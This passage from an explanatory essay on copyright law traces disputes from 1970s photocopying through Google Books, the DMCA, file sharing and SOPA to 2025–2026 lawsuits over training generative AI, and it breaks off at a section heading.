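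The history of the clearance centre partly supports Jacobs. Patry reports that publishers brought several lawsuits after 1976 and settled all of them before trial, so some companies may have bought licences to avoid being sued. Leval himself noted that companies had bargained hard with the centre because copiers had won both *Williams & Wilkins* and *Sony*. The price companies would pay depended partly on who they thought would win in court. Moss later warned federal agencies that if they routinely paid for copying that was fair use, courts might stop treating it as fair.

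The licensing market probably did not decide *Texaco* by itself, because Leval wrote that the other considerations already strongly favoured the publishers. But without the Copyright Clearance Center, he would have had much more trouble explaining why a ruling against copying would not harm science in the way the Court of Claims had feared.

Texaco asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the parties settled in May 1995 and Texaco took the annual licence. The Copyright Clearance Center still values the decision enough to have marked the appeal ruling's 25th anniversary with *Creating Solutions* (2021). CONTU had hoped that the Center's licences would spread to all photocopying, but they did not. Copy shops had to pay for the collections of readings they sold to students, but Samuelson notes that courts did not require universities to buy licences for their photocopying in general. Publishers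 who sued Georgia State University for posting book chapters online won only in part.

Xerox shipped its first plain-paper office copier in 1960. The first appellate ruling came 13 years later, the first statute 16 years later, and the appeals court's decision in *Texaco* 34 years later.

### Google's offer to the authors

In December 2004 Google announced that it would scan millions of books from large research libraries, including Harvard's and the University of Michigan's. Anyone would be able to search the full text, but for most books still in copyright, Google would show only "snippets" of about an eighth of a page around the search term. Google did not ask the copyright owners first. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued in September 2005 on behalf of authors generally, and five publishers sued the next month.

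In October 2008 the two sides proposed a lawsuit settlement that would have turned the search tool into a bookshop and a subscription library. Google would pay at least $60 for each book it had already scanned without permission. In return, it could sell access to whole out-of-print books unless the owner objected. Google would keep 37% of the revenue and send 63% to a new Book Rights Registry, which would deduct its own costs, then find and pay the copyright owners.

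The proposal would have given readers access to millions of books that no shop sold, and authors would have made money from books that no longer earned them anything. Judge Denny Chin nevertheless rejected it in March 2011.

The settlement was a problem because it would have bound people who had never agreed to it. The Authors Guild had brought a class action, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in a similar position. If a judge approves a settlement in such a case, it binds every member of the class who doesn't opt out. Many old books have copyright owners who can't be identified and who may not know they own the rights. These owners could not realistically opt out, so Google would have gained the right to sell their books because they had not objected.

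A class action can resolve claims about what a defendant has already done. The authors had sued Google for scanning books and showing snippets, but the deal would also have let the company sell whole copyrighted books without their owners' permission, which it had never done. Chin thought the parties were using the lawsuit to set up a future business arrangement, and that Congress should decide who may use books whose owners cannot be found. The deal would also have given Google a great advantage over its competitors, because another company that wanted to sell the same unclaimed books would have had to scan them, get sued and hope for a similar settlement. The Justice Department, Amazon and Microsoft were among the objectors.

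Private negotiators had also agreed on the two-cent royalty for piano rolls, but Congress then made it law, and a statute can bind people who took no part in the negotiations. The Google agreement would have worked much like a compulsory licence, but without a vote in Congress. Chin suggested that the parties include only owners who opted in. That would have removed most of his concerns, but it would also have excluded the unclaimed books, which were a large part of the deal's value. The parties never agreed to this. The publishers made their own deal with Google in 2012, and the authors continued their lawsuit.

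### The fair use rulings of 2013 to 2016

Chin ruled in November 2013 that Google's scanning and snippets were fair use. In June 2014, before deciding the authors' appeal, the appeals court ruled on a related lawsuit against HathiTrust, a digital library that universities had built largely from Google's scans. HathiTrust's search tool told users which pages contained a word but showed no text from copyrighted books without the owner's permission. The court held that this was fair use because a search index serves a different purpose from the books themselves. It also allowed HathiTrust to give full texts to people whose disabilities prevented them from reading print.

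Google's case was harder because Google was a commercial company and displayed some of the text. The appeals court ruled for Google in October 2015, in an opinion by Leval, who had joined that court after his decision in *Texaco*. He relied heavily on Google's limits on what people could see. Google permanently blocked one page in ten and one snippet on each remaining page. After weeks of searching, researchers working for the plaintiffs had found no more than 16% of any book, in scattered pieces. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016, more than ten years after the Authors Guild sued.

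The authors had also argued, as the publishers did in *Texaco*, that Google was depriving them of licence fees. The court in the HathiTrust case had ruled that lost fees count only when the copy can replace the original. Chickering's photocopy gave him the whole article, but someone who learns from a snippet that a book mentions a battle usually still needs the book. This rule doesn't eliminate the circularity problem, but it keeps copyright owners from creating a right to payment just by offering a licence. Samuelson adds that the courts found the authors' claims about a future licensing market too speculative.

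She also observes that by the time the courts ruled, "everyone was using" Google's book search. The delay may have helped Google, because Chin could describe actual benefits to librarians, researchers and readers, when in 2005 he would have had only Google's predictions. The authors had also had eight years to find evidence of lost sales and had little to show. The failed settlement added to the delay, taking up more than two years while Google kept scanning. By 2013 Google had copied more than 20 million books.

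There is no direct evidence that popularity changed the result. Neither court treated it as a separate reason for fair use, and other courts had already allowed search engines to copy whole images to make small previews. Napster lost despite being extremely popular. But the court in *Williams & Wilkins* had openly given weight to long-standing practice, so it is plausible that the judges were more reluctant to forbid a tool that scholars already relied on.

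Authors whose books Google had scanned got no payment under these rulings, although many would have received at least $60 a book under the rejected deal. The Copyright Office later proposed a collective licence for scanned books but did not pursue it after most responses were negative. Some uses of scans were still unlawful. In 2024 the same appeals court held that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, could not lend complete scans of publishers' books without permission, even though it tried to lend no more copies at once than it and its partner libraries held in print.

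## The internet: the 1998 bargain, file sharing and the defeat of SOPA

Google scanned library books itself, but on the internet users do most of the copying, and the companies that carry or store the copies often don't know what is in them. As they had with home recorders, copyright owners tried to hold the companies responsible for their users' copying. In 1998 Congress passed a compromise between copyright owners and these companies, and the two sides have argued over it ever since.

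### The White Paper and the telephone companies

In September 1995 a Clinton administration working group led by Bruce Lehman, the commissioner of patents, published a report known as the White Paper. According to *Digital Copyright* (Litman, 2001), the group reasoned that a computer makes a temporary copy of a work in its memory whenever someone views it, and that because copyright owners control copying, viewing anything on a screen required their permission or a legal exception. The group also considered internet providers liable for infringing files that passed through their equipment, even if the providers didn't know about the files.

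The White Paper presented all this as existing law, which Congress would barely need to change. Most copyright scholars disagreed, according to Litman, who was one of the law professors organising against it. A federal court in California soon took a narrower view in a case the Church of Scientology brought against Netcom, an internet provider, over church documents that a user had posted. The court held that a provider does not itself infringe by passing on messages automatically, but that it could be liable for contributing to infringement it knew about.

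Lehman expected Congress to pass a bill by the spring of 1996, but libraries, law professors, electronics manufacturers and online services formed an alliance against it. Much of the alliance's money came from the Home Recording Rights Coalition, the lobby that had grown out of the Betamax case. Telephone companies, which carried internet traffic, had more influence than most other opponents. They and the online services refused to let the bill move unless Congress limited their liability, and by that summer it had stalled.

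Lehman then tried to get the same rules into an international treaty, which Congress would have to implement. At a conference in Geneva in December 1996, other countries rejected the proposal on temporary copies and exempted companies that merely provide the means of communication. But the treaty required countries to act against people who break the technical protections on copyrighted works. This gave copyright owners a new reason to ask Congress for a law, though they still needed the telephone companies to stop blocking it.

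The two sides reached a deal in 1998 after more than three months of intensive bargaining. A congressional aide suggested protecting people who unknowingly viewed infringing material, but neither side liked the idea, and users had no representative in the talks. The Senate passed the bill 99–0. Libraries, universities and electronics companies won a few more concessions in the House, and President Clinton signed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) on October 28. During the negotiations the bill had grown from about 3,000 words to nearly 30,000.

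### A ban on breaking digital locks

The 1998 act gave copyright owners legal protection for digital locks, such as passwords and encryption. *Copyright Legislation for the "Digital Millennium"* (Ginsburg, 1999) explains that the act treats a lock on access differently from a lock on copying.

| Type of lock | Breaking it yourself | Making or selling a tool to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls access, such as encryption on a film | Illegal, with exceptions | Illegal |
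| Controls copying by someone who already has access | Not banned, though the copying may infringe | Illegal |

The ban on tools covers products whose main purpose is to break a lock, even if some buyers would use them lawfully. The rule in *Sony*, by contrast, could protect a manufacturer whose product had a lawful use.

Ginsburg gives the example of a $5 videodisc that a customer may watch three times, sold alongside a $25 disc with unlimited viewings. A customer who breaks the lock to watch the $5 disc a fourth time at home probably does not infringe copyright, which does not cover private viewing, but does violate the DMCA. Ginsburg thinks this can be justified because nobody could offer the cheaper disc without protection for the lock. Litman objects that the act has no general exception for fair use. Congress instead told the Librarian of Congress to review the ban on breaking access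 locks every three years and grant temporary exemptions.

The ban did little to help record companies against file sharing. Compact discs were not encrypted, so a listener could copy one to a computer without breaking any lock. Film studios encrypted their DVDs and benefited from the ban sooner. In 2001 an appeals court in New York upheld an order against a website that distributed a program for unlocking DVDs.

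### How a takedown works

Internet companies got safe harbours for four activities: carrying data, storing temporary copies to speed up delivery, hosting users' files, and linking to material through tools such as search engines. A company that meets the conditions owes no damages for its users' infringements.

The conditions for hosts are the most important in practice. A host must either not know about the infringing file or remove the file quickly once it finds out. If it can control what the user does, it must not profit directly from the infringement. It must respond to notices from copyright owners and, like every provider, have a policy on repeat infringers. It does not have to search for infringing files itself.

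Ginsburg illustrates the procedure with an imaginary French composer, Jacquie Holiday. A user who calls himself "Robin Hood" has posted her latest album on a website hosted by an American company, Pangaea.

1. Holiday sends Pangaea a signed notice that identifies her songs and the location of the files, and states that she believes in good faith that nobody authorised the posting.
2. Pangaea quickly removes the files and tells Robin Hood. It does not have to decide who is right, and Robin Hood cannot sue it for removing them.
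3. If Robin Hood does nothing, the files stay down. If he objects, he must send a counter-notice with his real name and address and agree that an American court may hear the case.
4. Pangaea forwards the counter-notice to Holiday. It must restore the files 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless she sues first. If the counter-notice arrived on Monday, March 1, 1999, Pangaea would have to put the album back between March 15 and March 19.

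Holiday can therefore get her album removed without going to court, but she may never get any money. In Ginsburg's example, 10,000 people visit the site before Pangaea acts. Pangaea owes nothing for their copies, and Robin Hood, who is 17, cannot pay.

The procedure also puts users' lawful material at risk. A host might have to defend a lawsuit if it ignores a notice, but it is safe if it removes a lawful parody. It therefore has good reason to remove material first and leave the user to object.

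### Why Napster and Grokster lost

Napster launched in June 1999, seven months after the DMCA became law. Its program let people copy music directly from one another's computers. The songs never passed through Napster's servers, but the servers kept an index of who was online and which songs they were offering. Record companies sued Napster that December.

Napster relied on *Sony*, pointing to lawful uses of its program such as sharing songs by new bands that wanted the publicity. In February 2001 the federal appeals court in California agreed that distributing the program did not by itself make Napster liable. But Napster also ran the index. It knew of specific infringing files and could have removed them from its listings, and it stood to gain because more music attracted more users. Napster also took part in each search, whereas Sony had no contact with its customers after they took the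 Betamax home.

The court also rejected the argument that users were making fair use of the songs, because they were getting free copies of music they would ordinarily have to buy. Annemarie Bridy, a copyright lawyer at Google, returns to this point in a panel discussion in *What's Past Is Prologue* (Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues, 2025), saying that file sharing moved existing works around more efficiently but produced nothing new. Napster shut down its service in July 2001.

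Napster's successors tried to avoid its fate by doing without a central index. Grokster and StreamCast distributed programs that let users' computers search one another, so the companies could not see what people were copying or remove a song. Two lower courts ruled that *Sony* protected the companies.

In June 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed those rulings. It left the *Sony* rule in place but held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement and takes active steps to encourage it. The evidence of that aim was strong. Both companies had tried to attract former Napster users, and neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files. They sold advertising, so they earned more when people used their programs more. A study for the copyright owners found that about 90% of the files on one of the networks were copyrighted.

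This became known as the inducement rule. Under it, two companies could distribute identical software and only one might be liable, because of what it had told its customers or written in its internal plans. The rule gave companies a reason to be careful about their marketing, but it could not stop file sharing. Grokster closed in November 2005. In 2010, eleven years after Napster's launch, a court shut down LimeWire, the last big service of this kind. By then many users had moved to BitTorrent, a file-sharing method that does not depend on any one company.

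Record companies also pursued users, which the film studios had avoided doing in the Betamax case. They sued or threatened to sue about 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008, then largely stopped.

### Why YouTube survived

YouTube opened in 2005 and let anyone post a video. Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, sued it in March 2007 for more than $1 billion over clips from Viacom programmes. YouTube's early record was not obviously better than Grokster's. Its employees estimated that 75% to 80% of the videos people watched contained copyrighted material, and Samuelson describes its officials as contemptuous of copyright.

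But YouTube complied with takedown notices. When Viacom sent it a list of about 100,000 videos in February 2007, YouTube removed nearly all of them by the next business day. In 2010 a trial judge ruled that the safe harbour protected YouTube from Viacom's lawsuit. The federal appeals court in New York agreed in 2012 that a host must know about specific infringing videos to lose that protection, not just that infringement is common, but it sent the case back to determine whether YouTube had known about particular clips. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled the next year.

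The safe harbour probably explains why YouTube fared better than Grokster. Congress designed it for companies that, like YouTube, store users' files and can remove them. Grokster did not store users' files and could not remove them. Without the safe harbour, YouTube would have had to defend itself under the ordinary rules of secondary liability, where its employees' messages might have damaged its case.

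YouTube also gave copyright owners a way to make money. Its Content ID system, introduced in 2007, compares new videos with a library of works that owners have supplied. An owner can block a matching video or take a share of the advertising revenue. Viacom did not seek damages for the period after the system was in place. Napster had also discussed licences with record companies, but it could not get enough licences before the courts forced it to close.

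### *Cox* and the value of a safe harbour

Internet providers accepted the DMCA's duties because they feared liability without its protection. The Supreme Court's ruling for Cox in March 2026 removed much of that fear.

Record companies sued Cox in 2018 over customers who shared music through BitTorrent and similar methods. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a monitoring company had sent Cox more than 160,000 reports of suspected infringement. Cox warned and suspended customers but rarely cut them off, and courts found its policy on repeat infringers too weak to qualify for the safe harbour. In 2019 a jury awarded $1 billion for more than 10,000 works, almost $100,000 each, as Stohr reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*.

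The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) reports that an appeals court then ruled that Cox had not profited directly from infringement, because customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. The court threw out the award but still held Cox liable for serving people it knew would infringe. All nine Supreme Court justices disagreed with that second finding.

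Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, limited contributory liability to the two grounds the Court had recognised in *Grokster* and *Sony*. Neither applied, because Cox had not promoted infringement and internet access has many lawful uses. The record companies argued that the safe harbours would be pointless if a provider could ignore repeat infringers without being liable. Thomas replied that the safe harbours are only a defence and do not create liability.

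Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. She wrote that internet providers no longer faced "any realistic probability of secondary liability", so they had little reason to follow the DMCA. This objection is strong for companies that only provide access, but weaker for companies like YouTube, which store the files and might still be liable on other grounds. Suzanne Hengl, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, does not expect the ruling to excuse platforms that ignore takedown notices.

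Copyright owners now want Congress to restore some of what they lost. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, suggested to a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that *Cox* had weakened providers' incentives to curb infringement, according to the Association of Research Libraries' *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*. Congress could write a broader rule on contributory liability into the statute, which Complete Music Update (2026) expects the music industry to support and technology companies to oppose.

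### SOPA, PIPA and the blackout of January 2012

Takedown notices do little against foreign websites that ignore them. In 2011 members of Congress introduced two bills to deal with such sites, the Protect IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate in May and the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House in October.

Both bills would have let the Justice Department ask a court to declare that a foreign site was dedicated to infringement. The court could then order internet providers to stop directing users to the site's address, search engines to stop linking to it, and payment and advertising companies to stop doing business with it. Copyright owners could also try to cut off a site's income, and the original version of SOPA would have let them do this by sending a notice to payment and advertising companies, without first going to court.

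Opponents saw this as a takedown system for whole websites. They feared that SOPA's broad definition of an offending site would cover sites where only some users infringed. Internet engineers also objected that the bills would interfere with the domain name system, which converts a name such as wikipedia.org into a computer's numerical address. Providers that gave false answers to these lookups, they said, would undermine security measures designed to detect such answers.

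The bills started with a strong advantage. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved PIPA without a dissenting vote, and about 40 senators cosponsored it. Film studios and record companies had the support of the US Chamber of Commerce and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of labour unions, two groups that rarely agree. At the House hearing on SOPA in November 2011, Google was the only clear opponent among the six witnesses. On January 18, 2012, the news organisation ProPublica counted 80 members of Congress in favour and 31 against, but more than 400 had not taken a position.

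That day the English-language Wikipedia blacked out its pages for 24 hours and asked American readers to contact their representatives. Readers saw the message 162 million times, and 8 million looked up contact details for their members of Congress. Google covered its logo with a black bar and collected 7 million signatures. PYMNTS, a news site about payments, reports that hundreds of websites joined the blackout, while the blackout's organisers claimed about 115,000.

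By the next day, ProPublica counted 65 supporters and 101 opponents. On January 20 the leaders of both chambers postponed the bills, and neither reached a floor vote.

The protest seems to have mainly affected members of Congress who had not taken sides. The bills lost 15 supporters overnight but gained 70 opponents, so at least 55 of the new opponents had probably been undecided. The bills were already in trouble before the blackout. Their sponsors had offered to drop or delay the domain name system provisions, and the White House had objected to them on January 14.

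In 1998 copyright owners faced telephone companies that wanted specific protections, which the owners could offer in return for support. Most people who protested in 2012 had nothing to negotiate and wanted Congress to drop the bills. The technology companies that opposed the bills could also reach millions of voters in a single day, free of charge, through their own websites. The opponents only had to block a new law, an advantage radio stations have long had over record companies.

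But the idea of site blocking survived. Van der Sar reports in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability* that lawmakers avoided the subject for more than a decade before introducing two new bills in September 2026. Their lead sponsors in the House, Zoe Lofgren and Darrell Issa, had both been prominent opponents of SOPA.

The new bills apply only to foreign sites, require a court order and let providers choose how to block. Issa's bill, unlike Lofgren's, would also cover virtual private networks, which route a user's traffic through another computer, and would protect internet providers from damages. *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Zoe Lofgren's office, blames the failure of earlier efforts on their lack of due process and their threat to free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights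 group that fought SOPA, opposes both bills, as Mullin (2026) explains in *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs* and Trendacosta (2026) in *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill's Name*. Both bills expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

### Why rights holders won in Europe

Record companies also complained about what they called the "value gap". YouTube could host their music under a safe harbour and remove it on request, so it could negotiate lower payments than a service such as Spotify, which needed permission before it played a song. Efforts to address this in American law failed, as Rosenblatt and Singer note, but those in the European Union succeeded.

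Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large platforms directly responsible for copyrighted works that their users upload. A platform needs a licence for these works. If it cannot get one, it avoids liability only by showing that it did three things:

- It made its best efforts to get permission.
- It made its best efforts to keep out works that the copyright owners had identified to it.
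- It removed infringing copies quickly after a notice and tried to stop people from posting them again.

The last requirement goes well beyond the DMCA. Under the DMCA, Robin Hood could post Holiday's album again the next day, and she would have to send another notice. In practice, a big platform needs software that checks uploads automatically. Newer and smaller platforms have lighter duties, and users keep the right to post quotations and parodies.

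Opponents organised on a scale similar to the SOPA protests. More than 5 million people signed a petition, the German-language Wikipedia shut down for a day, and tens of thousands marched in German cities. The European Parliament still passed the directive in March 2019, by 348 votes to 274. Poland challenged Article 17 as a threat to free expression, but the EU's highest court upheld it in 2022.

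The outcome differed partly because European lawmakers exempted nonprofit encyclopedias, sites for sharing open-source software, online marketplaces and personal cloud storage from Article 17. Wikipedia protested anyway, but fewer businesses had a direct interest in joining it. Article 17 also required YouTube to do more of what it already did with Content ID, while SOPA would have required internet providers to block entire sites.

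National interests probably mattered too. The biggest platforms were American, while many of the publishers, broadcasters and musicians who wanted payment were European. In 2012, Congress had faced a dispute with large American employers on both sides.

European rights holders also came close to losing. Before the final vote, the Parliament voted 317 to 312 against considering amendments that could have removed Article 17 from the directive. Several members later said they had pressed the wrong button, and their corrections would have reversed that result. The amendments might still have failed, but a win this narrow is weak evidence that Europe's political system reliably favours copyright owners.

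### Streaming and the Music Modernization Act

Listeners eventually moved from file sharing to streaming services such as Spotify, which pay for the music they play. These services negotiated with record companies for the recordings, but they also needed a mechanical licence for each song, a type of licence Congress created for piano rolls in 1909.

Songwriters could not refuse streaming services a licence, but a service had to notify the owner of every song or file a notice with the Copyright Office if it could not find the owner. Spotify offered tens of millions of tracks. A song often had several owners, and nobody had a complete list of who owned what. Services played many songs without a proper licence, and many songwriters went unpaid.

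A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. In December 2017 the music publisher Wixen sued Spotify for $1.6 billion over about 10,800 songs, or roughly the maximum for each one. The streaming services wanted protection from such claims, and publishers wanted higher royalties and a reliable way to collect them.

The Music Modernization Act of 2018 gave both sides what they wanted most. It replaced the song-by-song notices with a blanket licence for all songs, and set up the Mechanical Licensing Collective to identify the owners and pay them. Publishers and songwriters run the collective, and the streaming services cover its costs. The act also required the copyright royalty judges to set rates closer to what a free market would produce. In return, if an owner sued over past mistakes after January 1, 2018, services that followed the act's rules owed only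 the unpaid royalties. This limit did not cover Wixen's case, which was filed three days before the cutoff.

The House passed the bill 415–0 in April 2018. Congress combined it with the measure that required digital services to pay for recordings made before 1972, which won the support of record companies and older performers. The combined bill did not affect AM and FM stations, so they had no reason to block it. Opposition from the satellite radio company SiriusXM threatened the bill until the sponsors agreed to extend the company's existing royalty rate through 2027. The Senate then passed the bill without a recorded vote in September, and President Trump signed it on October 11.

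The collective began issuing licences in January 2021. The next month, 20 streaming services handed over about $424 million in royalties they had been holding because they could not match the songs to their owners.

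## Generative AI and copyright since 2022

Streaming services and music publishers could agree on the Music Modernization Act because both accepted that a service needs a licence for the songs it plays. AI developers deny that they need a licence to train a model, and no American statute directly addresses the question. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, copyright owners and AI developers have therefore fought mainly in court.

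Edward Lee (2025), a law professor who tracks the cases, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that 44 copyright suits against AI companies were pending in the United States. *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (Information is Beautiful, 2026) lists more than 100 suits filed against AI companies by June 2026, most of them over copyright. Music publishers brought most of the new copyright suits in August (Kim, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026*). *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts another eight in November.

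### The stages at which developers copy

To build a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, a developer first collects and stores a vast number of works. It then feeds copies of them through the model, which turns the text into numbers that represent the meanings of words and how they relate to one another. The finished model answers a user by predicting what text is most likely to come next. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which takes this outline from an earlier ruling in the litigation against OpenAI, notes that each stage may raise its own copyright questions.

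A company that took books from a pirate website may be liable for taking them even if training on them was lawful. A lawfully trained model may still reproduce somebody's article in an answer. Many chatbots also fetch web pages when a user asks a question, then summarise or quote them. This is called retrieval, and it involves copying that is separate from training.

### Anthropic's purchased and pirated books

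In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company had bought millions of printed books, scanned them and thrown away the paper. It had also downloaded more than 7 million books from pirate sites and kept them as a permanent library.

Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on June 23, 2025, that training the models was fair use. He considered it highly transformative, meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose than their authors intended. Anthropic could also scan the books it had bought, because each scan replaced a paper copy. But he found that fair use did not excuse the pirated library, and he ordered a trial over it.

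He then allowed the authors to sue on behalf of the owners of about 482,000 pirated books. Damages for wilful infringement normally range from $750 to $150,000 a work, so Anthropic faced between about $360 million and more than $70 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book before legal fees. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

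Unlike Google's rejected deal over scanned books, Anthropic's settlement covers only the company's past conduct. It requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and gives it no licence for later training.

The $1.5 billion settlement is a better guide to the cost of piracy than to the cost of training on unlicensed material, although Mills calls it a benchmark for developers that do such training. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have trained on the same books legally by buying one copy of each.

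### *Kadrey* and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a suit that 13 authors had brought. But he wrote that developers will often need permission to train on copyrighted work. He was worried about "market dilution", the possibility that a model will help people produce so many new books that the books it was trained on lose sales.

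Suppose a romance novelist sells 5,000 copies a year. A developer trains a model on her novel and thousands of others, and people use it to publish hundreds of romances that copy none of her sentences. Her sales fall to 3,000. Most copyright lawyers would call that lawful competition, but Chhabria would count the 2,000 lost sales as harm from copying her novel to train the model. The authors suing Meta presented no useful evidence of such losses, and he said they barely mentioned the issue.

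Alsup had already rejected the theory. He wrote that copyright law exists to encourage original work, "not to protect authors against competition". He compared the authors' complaint to objecting to schools teaching children to write well because the children might later write competing books. Chhabria replied that a class of schoolchildren can't produce countless books in almost no time. But both judges agreed that lost fees for training licences should not count as harm, because of the same circularity problem that Texaco had raised over photocopying.

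*What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and 'Market Floods'* (Slater and Sinnreich, 2025) argues that Chhabria assumed an outcome that earlier floods of cheap work did not produce. Publishers feared that paperbacks would drive serious hardcover authors out of business, but successful authors earned extra money by selling the paperback rights. The musicians' union feared synthesisers and drum machines, but musicians then used them to make records more cheaply. A former chief economist of Spotify estimates that more music now comes out in a day than in all of 1989, yet investors are paying high prices for old song catalogues.

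These examples are good evidence against presuming harm, but they don't rule it out. Paperbacks and videotapes gave people new ways to buy existing works, whereas a language model produces new ones. An industry can also grow while some of the people in it lose their livelihoods, as thousands of cinema musicians did when sound came to film. Fair use depends on the market for the copied work, so the rising value of the Red Hot Chili Peppers' catalogue doesn't offset a novelist's falling sales. Slater and Sinnreich accept that the effect on any one author is highly uncertain. That uncertainty hurts whichever side has to prove its case, and in *Kadrey* the lack of evidence hurt the authors.

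### Thomson Reuters and the first appeals ruling

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training found against the developer, Ross Intelligence, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross was a small company that had built a search engine for lawyers, which it hoped would replace Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw.

Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. The opinions themselves are free for anyone to copy. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), who wrote the decision in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross used the headnotes:

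1. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions.
2. The contractor's writers took many of the questions from headnotes, and labelled each passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
3. Ross trained its software on the memos, so that it learned which passages answer which kinds of question.
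4. The finished search engine showed lawyers passages from the opinions and never displayed a headnote.

A trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On September 29, 2026, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld that decision, holding that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross had used them for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross argued that training was different from republishing, but the court treated training as an intermediate step toward a rival product and called it "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

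The judges distinguished the case from those over chatbots. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross's software "was not a generative AI" because it only returned existing passages and created no new expression. The trial judge had made a similar point in 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The ruling binds only lower federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, and most of the big AI cases are in New York and California.

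Lawyers expect plaintiffs in generative AI cases to test the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, hopes the ruling will help those plaintiffs, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), criticises the court for protecting Westlaw's headnotes. It cites the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not cover a sentence if its idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

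The court's summary of its holding in *Ross* rests on direct competition and similar purpose. Mills reads the decision more broadly, as ruling out fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging. On the court's narrower reading, *Ross* poses the greatest risk to developers whose products do the same job as the works they copied. A chatbot that answers questions about the day's news fits that description better than one that helps a programmer fix code.

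### The case against OpenAI

The largest American dispute over AI training began in 2023, when the Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September and *The New York Times* sued it in December. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent about a dozen such cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The plaintiffs now include several other news publishers, and Microsoft is also a defendant.

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb wrote early in 2026 that the court was due to reach summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in August. The parties instead asked for summary judgment in September and finished their written arguments in late November. A hearing is next, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

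OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from articles and books without republishing them. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supports them, argues that developers analyse the works rather than copy them for people to read. This argument is close to the one that won the book-scanning cases. OpenAI also says its models rarely repeat their training data. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 833,000 chats, but a billion chats would contain 1,200 at the same rate.

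The news publishers reply that OpenAI copied their articles without a licence to build products that compete with them. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that they make the same objection to retrieval. Their retrieval claim may be the stronger one, because a reader who gets the substance of this morning's article from a chatbot has less reason to visit the newspaper's site, and that loss is much easier to trace than the effect of training on an old article. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

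A model can retain text that it rarely copies in ordinary chats. Mills & Reeve's *The government’s report on AI and copyright* (2026) quotes researchers who gave several leading models extra training in expanding plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not part of the extra training, so they must have retained the text from earlier training. Few users would go to that trouble, so the finding matters less for lost sales than for whether the model itself contains copies.

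The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If OpenAI lost and owed the $750 minimum for each work, it would owe $8.1 billion. The total could be far lower, because the law counts all the parts of a compilation, such as an issue of a newspaper, as one work.

On November 6 Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists many of those who filed them. The Recording Industry Association of America, book and music publishers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guilds support the plaintiffs. Libraries, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, technology trade groups, the investment firm Khosla Ventures and two AI companies that make images and video support OpenAI. The American Library Association and the Writers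 Guild were also on opposite sides in the Betamax case. Writers' organisations are less united this time, because Authors Alliance, which favours wide access to knowledge, filed for OpenAI.

### The government takes a side

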